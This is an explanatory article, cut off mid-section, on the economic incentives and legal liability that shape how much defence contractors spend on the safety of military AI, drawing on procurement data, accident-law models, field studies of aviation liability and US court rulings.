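# Do defence contractors have reason to make military AI safe? Incentives and oversight

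## Who builds military AI, who can be harmed, and what a safety standard asks

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage or drafting a supply plan. In the United States, which has the most public evidence, the customer is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War since 2025. It buys from contractors, private firms that build or supply military systems. The largest, which hold the main contract for a weapon, are called prime contractors, or primes.

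"Military AI" covers very different products. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that support decisions (by recommending targets, for instance) from those that control weapons, help with logistics or do office work, and argue that a criticism of one kind often does not apply to another. The harm from an error can also range from wasted time, when a chatbot misquotes the leave policy, to the deaths of everyone on a bus, when an image classifier mistakes it for a missile launcher.

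### Three ways it comes about

A government can order the system, as the US is doing with the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone that will fly alongside crewed US fighters. According to the US Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, General Atomics and Anduril won the contracts for the first aircraft. The Air Force buys the autonomy software separately, from a pool of six competing vendors, and plans to pick a main supplier by summer 2027. A vendor collects its whole licence fee only if the software gives operators the combat capability they need, as judged by their feedback and by performance in combat. The Air Force did not name safety as a separate measure. Safety may still affect the fee, because a pilot who feared a collision with the drone would presumably say so, but people on the ground give no feedback.

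A firm can also build a product at its own expense and find the military customer afterwards. OpenAI developed ChatGPT for the public, and in August 2026 the Pentagon added a version called ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. The Pentagon intends it for planning, policy, logistics and administration, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. By then ChatGPT had been exposed to ordinary customers, critics and plaintiffs for years, as military-only products have not. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, trace how Anduril took Lattice, software that fuses sensor data and flags what it detects, from surveillance towers on the US border into military drones. A firm that develops such a product before any military contract governs the work chooses the design and training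 data alone, and the Pentagon may first see the system when those choices are expensive to undo.

Government staff build some tools themselves. The US Army (2026) is creating VICTOR, an application that answers soldiers' questions from Army doctrine and lessons learned. A first group of users received it in August 2026, and the Army plans a wider launch in the autumn. VICTOR is only partly in-house, since IBTimes UK reported that an outside vendor, which the Army has not named, runs and fine-tunes the underlying models. Air University describes RAPID, a tool that a group of airmen wrote on nights and weekends, with no funding or formal programme. A lieutenant later used it at an exercise to prepare reports for decision makers. In DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools*, the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, called balancing soldiers' experiments with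 AI safety part of the "daily grind". Contract terms and the threat of a lawsuit against a supplier can't act as checks on a tool like RAPID, because it has no contractor.

### Who sells it

The old primes still dominate defence spending as a whole. Toh and Ayoub's analysis of procurement records gives these figures for fiscal year 2025:

| Firm | Defence revenue, fiscal 2025 | Median annual growth, 2016–2025 |
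|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | not given |
| RTX | $35 billion | not given |
| Anduril | $912 million | 143% |
| Palantir | $903 million | 54% |

Anduril and Palantir together took in less than 3 per cent of what Lockheed Martin did, but they are growing very fast. Among the hundred contractors with the largest defence revenues in 2025, Anduril had the highest typical growth rate and Palantir the fifth highest. This ranking calls for some caution, because several building firms are also in the top ten for growth, and a company that starts near zero doubles easily. Contracts are better evidence that work is shifting to these two firms. In 2025 the Army combined 75 agreements with Palantir into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and Anduril replaced Microsoft as lead contractor on a programme to develop a headset for soldiers.

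None of these figures is a share of a military AI market. Lockheed Martin's revenue includes sales of many aircraft and missiles, and the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026 pays for much besides AI. Outsiders cannot calculate the shares because intelligence bodies may classify their spending and the military keeps its inventories of AI systems secret.

### One customer and its contracts

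A firm that makes targeting software can sell it to almost nobody except its own defence ministry and, with that government's permission, some allied ones. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. In a consumer market, a company whose kettles scald people loses customers even if nobody wrote down beforehand that kettles should not scald. A single buyer, however, has to decide what it wants, put that in the contract and check what arrives. If it rewards range and early delivery, a firm that spends its money on extra testing instead may lose the competition.

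The buyer has less power than this suggests. Toh and Ayoub note that many older weapon programmes depend on three suppliers at most, so the Pentagon cannot easily drop a poor one. Suppliers also lobby to influence what the buyer wants. In 2025, Lockheed Martin spent $11.7 million on lobbying, Palantir spent $4.4 million (about double its 2020 figure) and Anduril spent $1.7 million (about triple its 2020 figure). The buyer also needs people who can tell careful work from careless work, and it may not have them. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of the Pentagon and three other agencies by Congress's Government Accountability Office, some officials reported difficulty getting technical experts to evaluate contractors' AI proposals.

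The form of the contract determines who pays for extra care. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the firm's allowable costs plus a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm receives an agreed price and bears its own overruns. Suppose an engineer proposes $5 million of bad-weather trials that the contract does not require. With cost reimbursement, the government pays if its officials accept the expense, so the firm loses little by asking. With a fixed price, the $5 million comes out of the firm's profit. But so do repairs after a failed acceptance test, which gives the firm a reason to find those faults early. Neither form rewards the firm for finding faults that nobody will test for, unless the harm later leads to a lawsuit or a lost order.

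Newer firms often work under "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from many ordinary procurement rules, including those on competition and certified cost data, and let the contractor keep more of the intellectual property. Congress created them as a pilot in 1989 to draw in universities and others that did not normally work with the military, and has since opened them to the whole department. Spending on them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to GAO figures that Toh and Ayoub cite. Most of the money has gone to the primes, which often qualify because the law defines a "nontraditional" contractor so broadly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has made these agreements one of two defaults for buying software; the other treats the software as a commercial product.

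The rules that no longer apply were written to control prices, and the parties can still negotiate safety terms. But the exemptions leave the buyer knowing less about the work. Certified cost data can include a breakdown of labour, which might show how many hours a firm spent on testing. The Pentagon has gone without this data for some products with an obvious military purpose, applying the exemption for commercial items to licences for Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps commanders choose targets, and to Anduril's maritime drones.

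### Who can be harmed, and what they can do about it

Safety risk here means the chance that a system unintentionally harms its operators, friendly forces, civilians or property. The people at risk have very different ways to object.

| Who | Sue the firm | Complain | Refuse the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Sometimes | Yes, to commanders, inspectors general and Congress | Rarely, once under orders |
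| Friendly forces nearby | Sometimes | Yes, though often only after an accident | No |
| Bystanders in peacetime, such as people near a test range | Yes, in domestic courts | Yes, to officials and the press | No |
| Civilians in a war zone | Hardly ever with success | To the force that harmed them | No |

Even people who can sue may lose because of the government contractor defence, a US rule that shields a firm from design-defect claims if it built what the government approved and warned of the dangers it knew about. Civilians harmed in war have the least recourse. Toh and Ayoub describe an ad hoc compensation system as about the only option for victims of US military action.

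Soldiers' complaints do have some effect, though slowly. A congressman disclosed in 2023 that a majority of those who tried the Microsoft headset had reported at least one physical impairment. By then the programme had cost about $1.5 billion, and the Army has yet to select an effective prototype. Commanders can also stop using a tool for a job it does badly. Colonel Ryan Bell, whose brigade of the 101st Airborne Division gave each staff section its own chatbot, told Breaking Defense (2026) that language models are no good for developing courses of action because they do not understand three-dimensional space. But it is easier for commanders to stop using a planning aid than a weapon in the middle of a fight.

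### What counts as safety

Officials and firms often use "safe" for two other things. One is cybersecurity, the protection of a system and its data against attackers. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT Mil after months of security testing. The product holds an accreditation called Impact Level 5, which allows it to handle controlled but unclassified information. A chatbot with perfect data security could still invent a fuel figure or agree with a soldier's wrong guess. Some experts raised the second worry about the Army's own chatbot in Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026).

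Safety is a separate question from whether an intended use is lawful or right. If a commander unlawfully orders a strike on a hospital and the drone hits it exactly, the order is a crime, but the drone has worked as intended. If the order is lawful but the drone veers into the house next door, that is a safety failure.

Safety and security overlap in places. Basic electronic jamming defeated drones that US start-ups sent to Ukraine, and a drone that is unable to navigate can crash into anyone.

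### Why learned software is harder to test

Weapons that can fire without a human decision on each shot are decades old. The Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air-defence system can both do this under defined conditions. ARI, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, stresses that these systems follow IF-THEN rules that engineers wrote. A hypothetical rule might mark an object as a threat if it approaches faster than a set speed and does not answer an identification signal. A tester can try speeds just above and just below the limit. Such systems have still had tragic accidents, but investigators can trace afterwards which rule the software applied.

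A machine-learned system gets its behaviour from examples. Developers show a neural network a large set of labelled images, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes the rule for identifying a "tank" or can reliably extract it from the network afterwards. The contract requirement therefore tends to become a score, say 95 per cent of vehicles correctly identified in a test set, and that score holds only for images like those in the set. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do badly over Russia or Germany, though its confidence scores might still be high.

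Field trials can mislead in a less obvious way when developers retune a system after each one. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a weapon trained on data from many climates but tested only in temperate Europe. Each retuning fits the weapon more closely to the test conditions, and its performance in the tropics can get worse even though its training data included them. Performance may also drift after the system enters service.

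More trials help, but showing that failures are rare takes many of them. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence that the true failure rate is below *p*, that chance must be under 5 per cent, which requires roughly *n* = 3/*p* trials. A claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 uses therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, in conditions that match real use. The same arithmetic applies to any software tested without examining its code. Testers can read the code of a system built from hand-written rules, so they depend less on trials. Retraining a learned model also puts its earlier results in doubt.

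### The comparison with a carmaker

A public-safety standard is a duty that civilian law places on makers of products that can hurt the public. Examples are testing before sale, incident reporting, outside audits and liability for defects. Cars show how several pressures work together. A US carmaker certifies its own vehicles against federal standards, but it must report safety defects to the regulator and recall the affected cars. In the European Union, an authority approves each type of car before sale. Buyers read crash-test ratings, people injured by a defect can sue, and insurers charge more to cover models with expensive claims.

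These pressures apply only partly to a firm whose sole customer is a military. The people who buy its products are seldom the people those products endanger. The military also does much of the regulating. The Pentagon, for example, wrote its own policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, and can waive the senior review that the policy requires. Some of the people injured can go to court, but in practice most of the rest cannot. Insurers care about a product's faults only to the extent that someone can make the firm pay for them.

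## What economic theory and field studies say about spending on safety

A firm that paid for every precaution and every injury its product caused would have good reason to weigh one cost against the other, but a defence contractor usually pays for only part of each. A standard model from the economics of accident law helps to work out how this affects the contractor's spending on safety.

### A firm that pays part of the bill

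Suppose a contractor is building a drone that might have one serious accident during its years in service. Counting deaths, injuries and wrecked equipment in money, the accident would do *H* = $500 million of harm. If the firm spends nothing on safety, the probability of the accident is *p*₀ = 10 per cent. Spending an amount *s* lowers the probability to

*p*(*s*) = *p*₀ · exp(−*s*/*k*)

where *k* = $5 million. Every $3.5 million of spending roughly halves the remaining risk, so the first few million buy much more safety than the last few. All these figures are invented, but the pattern they produce is general.

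The firm bears a share *c* of the safety spending and a share *L* of the harm. *L* covers whatever an accident costs the firm, including damages, repairs and lost orders. The firm picks *s* to minimise its own expected cost:

*c*·*s* + *L*·*p*(*s*)·*H*

One more dollar of safety costs the firm *c*, and it lowers the firm's expected share of the harm by *L*·*p*₀·*H*·exp(−*s*/*k*)/*k*. The firm stops spending when the two amounts are equal, which happens at

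*s* = *k* · ln(*L*·*p*₀·*H* / (*c*·*k*))

If the logarithm is negative, even the first dollar is a bad investment, so the firm spends nothing. Substituting the solution into the formula for risk gives the accident probability the firm settles on, which is (*c*/*L*)·(*k*/*H*), up to the ceiling of 10 per cent. Here *k*/*H* is 1 per cent.

| Case | *L* | *c* | Safety spending | Accident risk | Spending plus expected harm |
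|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, firm's own money | 1 | 1 | $11.5m | 1% | $16.5m |
| Little liability, fixed price | 0.1 | 1 | $0 | 10% | $50m |
| Little liability, costs partly shared | 0.1 | 0.2 | $8.0m | 2% | $18.0m |
| Little liability, cost reimbursement | 0.1 | 0.1 | $11.5m | 1% | $16.5m |
| Little liability, nearly everything reimbursed | 0.1 | 0.05 | $15.0m | 0.5% | $17.5m |

A firm that is liable for all the harm spends $11.5 million on safety, the amount that minimises the combined cost of safety spending and expected harm. If it is liable for only a tenth of the harm and is paid a fixed price, it spends nothing, and the expected harm rises from $5 million to $50 million. This can happen even if the managers care about the harm, because spending the $11.5 million would leave the firm an expected $7 million worse off, and a rival that skipped the spending could underbid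 it.

Under cost reimbursement, the firm still bears only a tenth of the harm, but it also pays only a tenth of the cost of preventing it, so it again spends $11.5 million. The ratio *L*/*c* determines how much it spends. To judge a contractor's incentives, one therefore has to know who pays for the tests as well as whether the contractor has legal protection, such as the government contractor defence that the U.S. Supreme Court laid down in *Boyle* (1988).

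The ratio also makes some popular reforms look less attractive. Moving a programme from cost reimbursement to a fixed price is a common way to control overruns, but in this example it cuts the firm's safety spending from $11.5 million to zero, even though its legal exposure is unchanged. A firm that develops a product at its own expense is in the same position as one on a fixed-price contract (*c* = 1), unless it fears losing a lot of business after an accident.

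Many real contracts fall in between. Williamson (1967), in *The Economics of Defense Contracting*, examined the incentives under cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts and under incentive-fee contracts, where the firm gains from savings and loses from overruns. The row with *c* = 0.2 roughly represents an incentive-fee contract. The firm pays 20 cents of each dollar spent on safety and stops spending when the risk falls to 2 per cent.

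### What the arithmetic leaves out

Reimbursement works in the table because every dollar billed as safety spending buys safety. A real contractor could bill idle engineers to the safety budget, or commission long reports that nobody uses to change the design. If half of what it bills is padding, the government pays for $23 million of work to get $11.5 million of safety. If all of it is padding, the risk remains 10 per cent, however good the paperwork looks. The government therefore needs someone who can tell whether the money bought any safety, which is difficult even for a brake and more so for a learned model.

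Fixed-price contracts avoid padded costs, which is a large part of their appeal. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA 2013), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, describes how fixed-price production contracts reward a firm for investing in ways to get its costs below the agreed price. The government eventually discovers the savings. This works well when the firm finds a cheaper way to machine a wing, but the firm can earn the same reward by shortening its test campaign.

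The model also assumes that the firm can pay. A start-up with $50 million in assets cannot lose more than $50 million, so full liability for a $500 million accident is in practice *L* = 0.1. Insurance could close some of this gap if the insurer inspects the work and charges careless firms more. Lockheed Martin has far more assets to lose, so the threat of a large judgment should in principle influence the old primes more than small newcomers.

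The formula also assumes, more problematically, that the firm knows its own risk. Suppose the true starting risk is 10 per cent, but the engineers believe it is 1 per cent because the drone did well in trials that resembled its training data. Even with full liability and its own money at stake, the firm would then spend nothing more on safety, according to the formula. Liability gives a firm a reason to reduce the risks it believes exist. It may also give the firm a reason to look for others, but the formula leaves that out, and a team under a deadline may not want to find them.

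### Quality that a contract cannot specify

If safety were easy to describe, the government could write it into the contract and refuse to pay without it. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) model what happens when such a requirement is hard to describe. They apply the model mainly to private prisons, but they list defence procurement among the other activities it may help explain.

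In their model, a government needs a service and a single manager provides it, either as a public employee or as the owner of a private firm. The two sign a contract for a basic version. Afterwards the manager can look for cheaper methods, which tend to lower quality, or for improvements, which tend to raise costs. The contract is too vague to forbid either. Both can see the quality of the result, but neither could prove it in court.

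In the model, a manager's incentives depend on whether he needs the government's approval to make a change. A private owner can adopt a cheaper method without approval and keeps the whole saving. To be paid for an improvement, he has to negotiate with the government, and they split the gain evenly. A public employee needs approval for both kinds of change and gets a smaller fraction of the gain, partly because the government could replace him and still use some of his ideas. The private owner therefore tries harder than the employee both to improve the service and to cut its cost. He typically cuts cost too much, because he ignores the effect on quality.

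Suppose a drone contract calls for "adequate" field trials, and an engineer finds that replacing half of them with simulation would save $2 million. The change is worthwhile if it adds $1 million to the expected harm, but not if it adds $20 million. A private firm that bears little of the harm would make the change in either case.

Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut never destroys more value than it saves. They admit that this assumption matters, since failing to train prison guards, for example, could do damage that exceeds the savings. For weapons, the assumption looks wrong. In the drone example, cutting the whole $11.5 million of safety work adds $45 million to the expected harm, or about four dollars of harm for every dollar saved. In their model, the case for in-house provision gets stronger as cost cutting does more damage to quality, so relaxing the assumption should further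 strengthen the case for using government staff.

However, contracting out does better in the model when the government badly needs new ideas, and typically when contractors compete. Both points are somewhat relevant to military AI. Airmen may be able to write a reporting tool in their spare time, but they are unlikely to build a fighter drone that way. The model does not imply that in-house work is careful either, since public employees have weak incentives to cut corners and equally weak incentives to improve anything.

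The model fits weapons unusually well in assuming that the supplier has no other customer and the government has no other supplier ready. But it also assumes that the buyer can see improvements, which is often not true of military AI. A prison inspector can see whether inmates are well fed, but a procurement office may not know which images went into a classifier or which failures the developers decided to ignore. A buyer will not pay for an improvement it can't see, so the firm does not get even its half of the gain. To that extent, the model is too optimistic about firms that sell military AI.

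In *Economic Incentives and the Defense Procurement Process*, Rogerson (1994) applied incentive theory to defence buying, covering incentive problems within the government as well as those between the government and its suppliers. An earlier article of his, which IDA draws on, treats the profits that officials allow contractors as prizes for innovation. The firm that wins the design competition gets the production orders and the profit on them. This is a powerful incentive, but it favours qualities that judges can measure quickly, such as range, over avoiding a one-in-a-thousand navigation failure.

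### Who should carry the risk

An obvious response is to make contractors fully liable and let them decide how much to spend on safety. *The Government Contractor Defense*, a 1991 law review article by Ronald Cass and Clayton Gillette, treats liability as a problem of how the government and its supplier should allocate risk by contract. Who pays after an accident then matters less than it first appears, because the firm can include the risk in its price. In the drone example, a fully liable firm would add about $16.5 million to its bid: $11.5 million for safety work and $5 million for expected damages. The taxpayer pays both amounts, but benefits because the firm now chooses to do the safety work.

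The government is much better able than the firm to absorb a $500 million loss, even though the firm seems the natural party to carry the risk of bad code, having written it. The government also controls much of the danger. If a commander sends the drone into a blizzard it was never meant to fly in, making the firm pay does nothing to improve the commander's judgement, and it raises the price of the next drone.

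Dividing the loss between the maker and the user does not fully solve this either. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, explain why with a model in which both can prevent accidents. If the maker bears 60 per cent of the loss and the user 40 per cent, each takes precautions as though the accident were smaller than it is. No division gives both the full incentive. Contracts can solve part of the problem by requiring particular precautions from each side, but specifying and checking those precautions is again difficult.

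A contract between the government and a firm can also affect people who are not party to it. *Post-Katrina Reconstruction Liability* (Schooner and Siuda-Pfeffer, 2006) considers third parties whom federal contractors might harm after the hurricane. Someone who lives near a test range did not agree to any allocation of risk and got no discount for accepting it. The government and the firm can both benefit from a contract because it leaves that neighbour with the loss.

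### Would a military buyer insist on safety anyway?

The best counterargument is that the customer has strong reasons of its own to care about safety. Its pilots will fly next to the drone, weapons that crash or jam lose battles, and wrecked aircraft cost money to replace. The Pentagon also has test ranges, a very large budget and the power to refuse delivery. Having a single buyer may even help, because a military that buys the whole production run gets the whole benefit of testing it, whereas each buyer of a kettle hopes that someone else will check the wiring. On this view, a contractor's weak incentives do not matter much, because the buyer will demand the $11.5 million of safety work and pay for it.

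This is partly right, and the military's concern for its own losses also protects civilians when the same fault endangers both them and the troops, as when a drone falls out of the sky. Suppose $400 million of the harm would fall on the military's own people and equipment, and $100 million on civilians whom the military ignores completely. The military would still want $10.4 million of safety work, which would bring the risk down to 1.25 per cent. The civilians would get nearly as much protection as if the military had counted the harm to them.

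When a classifier mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, nearly all the harm falls on the people in the bus. If the military bears only 5 per cent of it, through compensation and bad press, the formula puts safety spending at zero. Real armed forces have further reasons to avoid such errors, including the law, their officers' consciences and the cost of a wasted missile. Still, self-interest is a strong reason to protect operators and a much weaker one to protect civilians in a war zone.

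Delay complicates the buyer's interest, because soldiers can also die when a weapon arrives late. If each dollar of testing also causes a delay that commanders would pay three dollars to avoid, testing effectively costs them four dollars for every dollar spent, and they would stop at $4.6 million of safety work and a 4 per cent risk. That is four times the risk that someone with no deadline would choose, and it is hard to reconcile with the standard for a family car, though a general in the middle of a war could defend it. The Pentagon's recent policies reward fast delivery, which encourages less testing in peacetime too.

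Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, agree that safety serves the military's interest but think the US is neglecting it. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. They argue that AI companies have used the idea of an arms race with China to justify risk thresholds that established safety engineering standards would not allow. They warn that adversaries could exploit the resulting systems, and that the systems could lead commanders into deadly mistakes. If they are right, a buyer can have an interest in safety and still act against that interest because it believes its suppliers about the danger of going slowly.

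Much of this draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found formal risk analysis. Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide how much risk was acceptable. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He also observed that military organisations tend to give more weight to risks to the group than to risks to each individual. This is sensible for an army, but the amount of safety it wants for itself may not be what its soldiers or the public would choose. However, the warning about AI is a forecast, and the comparison with nuclear power is limited because a planning chatbot and a reactor fail in very different ways.

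Treating the military as a single actor is also a simplification. Rogerson considered incentive problems within government, and they are easy to imagine here. A programme manager may be promoted for delivering on time and may have moved to another programme when an accident happens six years later. The pilots who will fly beside the drone want it to be safe, but they do not sign the contract.

An official who wants safe products must also be able to recognise them. Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2018), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, combined data on the skills of US federal buying offices with data on how their contracts turned out. A simple comparison could mislead, because an agency may give its hardest contracts to its best offices, so they used an instrumental variable, a source of variation in competence that should not itself affect the contracts. They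 estimated what would happen if every federal bureau were as competent as NASA, and found that the differences between bureaus had large effects. The study measured outcomes such as delays and cost overruns, so it does not show that competent buyers get safer products. But safety flaws can be harder to see than delays, and an office that handles visible problems badly seems unlikely to notice that a classifier's test set contained no examples with snow. The difficulty that some officials reported to the GAO in finding technical experts is therefore a safety concern as well as a staffing one.

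### Scoring suppliers on past work

A buyer can raise *L* without going to court by giving the next contract to another firm. If a drone maker would lose $250 million in expected profit from future orders after an accident, it has the same incentive as if it bore half the harm. Even with complete legal immunity, it would spend $8 million of its own money on safety and reduce the risk to 2 per cent. But the firm has to believe the threat. If the Pentagon has few alternatives and would switch suppliers only one time in four, the firm would spend $1.1 million and the risk would be 8 per cent.

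In private business, rewards for past performance complement contracts and sometimes substitute for them (FREE Policy Briefs, 2014). *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (2016), by Francesco Decarolis, Giancarlo Spagnolo and Riccardo Pacini, provides the most relevant field evidence. It studies a large Italian utility that had been awarding contracts for work on its network on price alone. The utility then told its suppliers that inspectors' scores for safety and quality would also count towards future awards. Suppliers complied with roughly a quarter of the audited items at the start, and with most of them after the announcement.

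This is encouraging because the suppliers responded to the prospect of losing work, without lawsuits. But a utility is well placed to make that threat. It awards many similar contracts, so a bad score soon hurts a supplier, and its inspectors can visit a site and see whether a crew has put up barriers. The study also covers only one utility, whose suppliers may have had unusually large scope to improve if they were failing most checks at the start. It is evidence that firms respond to what the buyer scores, but we can't tell from it whether they would also have done better on things the buyer could not see.

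Weapons are a harder case in nearly every respect. A large programme may come up once in a decade, with two or three credible bidders. Accidents are also too rare to reveal much about how careful a firm is. In the drone example, suppose the buyer initially thinks the firm is equally likely to be careless, with a 10 per cent risk of an accident over the drone's service life, or careful, with a 1 per cent risk. If the drone completes its service life without an accident, the buyer should still put the chance that the firm was careless at 48 per cent, because even a careless firm has a 90 per cent chance of a clean record.

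It makes more sense to score a firm's safety work than outcomes that depend partly on luck. Inspectors could check whether a firm tested in bad weather, recorded near misses, and repeated the old tests after retraining the model. These are closer to the items on the utility's checklist, and a buyer can observe them during development, while the design can still change. The danger is that firms learn to satisfy the checklist, for example by repeating the old tests every time without ever adding a new one.

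The US government already rates its suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the “Past Performance” of Federal Contractors* describes how officials store their evaluations, along with any response from the contractor, in government databases. Federal law generally requires agencies to consider past performance in negotiated procurements above a certain dollar amount, where the award goes to the bid offering the best value. But agencies aren't bound by the ratings, and the factors evaluated include a firm's dealings with small businesses and its tax delinquencies. A strong record on schedule and price could easily outweigh a weak one on testing. The official writing the evaluation may also need the firm's cooperation for another ten years, and so have a reason to be generous. Other transaction agreements have looser rules, so a buyer using one may have to make its own arrangements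 for ratings to count.

A rating system might also protect incumbents. FREE Policy Briefs noted that little was known about whether ratings based on past performance necessarily make it harder for new sellers to enter. A two-year-old defence start-up has none of the evaluations that Lockheed Martin has accumulated over decades. US law requires agencies to treat a firm without a record neither favourably nor unfavourably. That is fair to the newcomer, but on its first contract the firm has no rating to lose or to recommend it, so the buyer has to rely on inspecting the work.

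### What happened when light-aircraft makers lost their liability

The other field study concerns civilian aircraft. In 1994, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred product-liability claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Lawsuits fell sharply, from as many as 900 a year for typical manufacturers in the early 1980s to about 80 in 2001, according to GAO figures that Helland and Tabarrok cite. If liability makes products safer, one might have expected accidents to rise.

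Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, the published version of the 2008 working paper, used the liability cut-off at aircraft age 18 to estimate the effect, and found that accidents fell. Tabarrok reports in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 per cent.

In their working paper, Helland and Tabarrok drew a sample of 20,000 aircraft from the US registry, covering 1982 to 2003, and matched it with official accident records. Old aircraft differ from new ones in many ways, so they compared the gap in accident rates between aircraft over and under 18 years old before the law with the gap afterwards, while allowing for each aircraft's model, year of manufacture and age. Their preferred estimate was that the accident rate fell by about 11 per cent, from roughly 7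 accidents a year per 1,000 aircraft.

They then tested whether the result held up. Using only the years after 1994, they looked at aircraft as they turned 18 and again found a fall of about 11.5 per cent. When they assumed that Congress had passed the law in 1987, the effect disappeared, as expected. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old with 19-year-old aircraft gave a fall of about 15 per cent, but it was not statistically significant.

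Their explanation is that owners and pilots became more careful once they could no longer sue. After the law, owners kept about 5 per cent fewer aircraft of a given model in active use, and night flying fell by about two thirds, from a small base. To study other precautions, they looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, because they expected the pilots involved to be fairly typical. In that group, more crews wore seat belts and filed flight plans after the law, and inspections within the previous year rose by 14.5 per cent.

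The working paper's estimate of the overall fall in accidents is more trustworthy than its estimate of lives saved. When the paper separates accidents by severity, only minor ones appear to fall. These were just 12 per cent of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to produce the overall fall of 11 per cent. The authors call this implausibly large and put little weight on it. But the paper also estimates that the law saved 58 lives a year, by applying the 11 per cent to accidents of every kind. It is hard to see how so many deaths could have been avoided if serious accidents did not decline.

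The makers had designed and built the aircraft in this study at least 18 years earlier, mostly while they were still fully liable, so any change had to come from the users. That makes the study useful to economists, but it is not evidence that contractors build safer weapons when nobody can sue them. In the study's model, less liability makes users more careful and makers less careful, so accidents involving new products could rise or fall. For a drone that is still being designed, the effect on makers is the one that matters.

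The finding about users may not apply to weapons either. A private pilot who feels exposed can choose not to fly at night, but a soldier under orders often has no such choice and was already risking his life before the law changed. Commanders have some of the pilot's freedom because they can restrict a system to conditions where it works well, though they would need to know what those conditions are. Helland and Tabarrok caution that aviation is heavily regulated and that its customers have plenty of safety information, so it is unclear whether users of other products would respond as pilots did. Secret test results and classified accident reports make this a much bigger problem for weapons.

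A second study of the same industry gives a better reason to worry that liability can reduce safety. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that a 775 per cent rise in liability expenses between 1976 and 1986 cut sales of new light aircraft by 90 per cent. Pilots kept flying old aircraft, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also drove some buyers to homebuilt planes, which crash more often. The argument assumes that liability caused the collapse in sales, but other economic changes in those years may have contributed.

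The Pentagon is less sensitive to price than a hobby pilot, so a similar collapse in orders is unlikely. But the same effect could still occur on a smaller scale. If liability or testing rules make an approved tool expensive or slow to arrive, a unit may keep using older, more dangerous equipment or hastily write its own software. Anyone comparing safety standards for military AI needs to consider what soldiers would use in the meantime.

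## What courts have decided about contractors' liability

How much a contractor pays for harm depends on who can sue it and whether anyone else shares the cost. American courts first considered claims by soldiers, and their rulings led injured soldiers to sue the manufacturers.

### Why soldiers sue the manufacturer

The U.S. Supreme Court decided three claims together in *Feres v. United States* (1950). A soldier named Feres died in a barracks fire, and his executrix alleged that the Army should have known the heating plant was defective. Surgeons operating on another man after his discharge found an Army medical towel in his stomach. A third man died after Army surgeons treated him. All three claims relied on the Federal Tort Claims Act, a 1946 law that makes the US government liable for its employees' negligence much as a private person would be.

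The Court rejected all of them, holding that the government owes nothing under the Act for injuries "incident to service". It reasoned that no private employer resembles an army, and that a soldier's rights should not depend on which state he is posted to. Congress had also already provided pensions. The third man's widow stood to receive more than $22,000 from the government, while the most she could have won under Illinois law was $15,000. A later decision added that lawsuits over orders would damage discipline.

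Several justices now dislike the *Feres* rule. The Supreme Court declined to reconsider it in *Beck v. United States* in November 2025, but Sotomayor (2025) agreed with a dissenting colleague that *Feres* is "a difficult decision to justify".

*Feres* protects the government but not the firm that built the equipment, which leaves the firm as the obvious defendant. *Stencel Aero Engineering Corp. v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1977, began when the ejection system of an F-100 fighter malfunctioned in an emergency and permanently injured Captain John Donham. He received a pension of about $1,500 a month and sued for $2.5 million. Stencel had built the system to government specifications, with some government parts. It argued that the specifications and parts were to blame, so the government should repay anything Stencel owed Donham.

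The Court refused, by 7 votes to 2, to make the government repay Stencel. The pension scheme capped what the government would pay for a service injury, and repaying Stencel would get round the cap. A trial would also still involve officers testifying about each other's decisions. The majority saw nothing unfair in this, because an appeals court had first ruled the same way in 1964 and Stencel could have allowed for the risk when it negotiated its contract. But other appeals courts had since seemed to disagree. Also, Stencel's contract was with the prime contractor, North American Rockwell, so Stencel could charge the government for the risk only through that company.

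Justice Marshall, dissenting, argued that if the same ejection system had fallen on a civilian's house, the civilian could sue the government and nothing in *Feres* would stop Stencel from seeking repayment. In a 1983 case involving Lockheed, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a contractor to seek repayment under a compensation law for civilian federal employees. When a soldier is injured, however, a contractor can end up paying the full damages even if the military was partly at fault. This gives a firm good reason to object to a dangerous specification, or at least to charge more for following it.

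### The helicopter hatch

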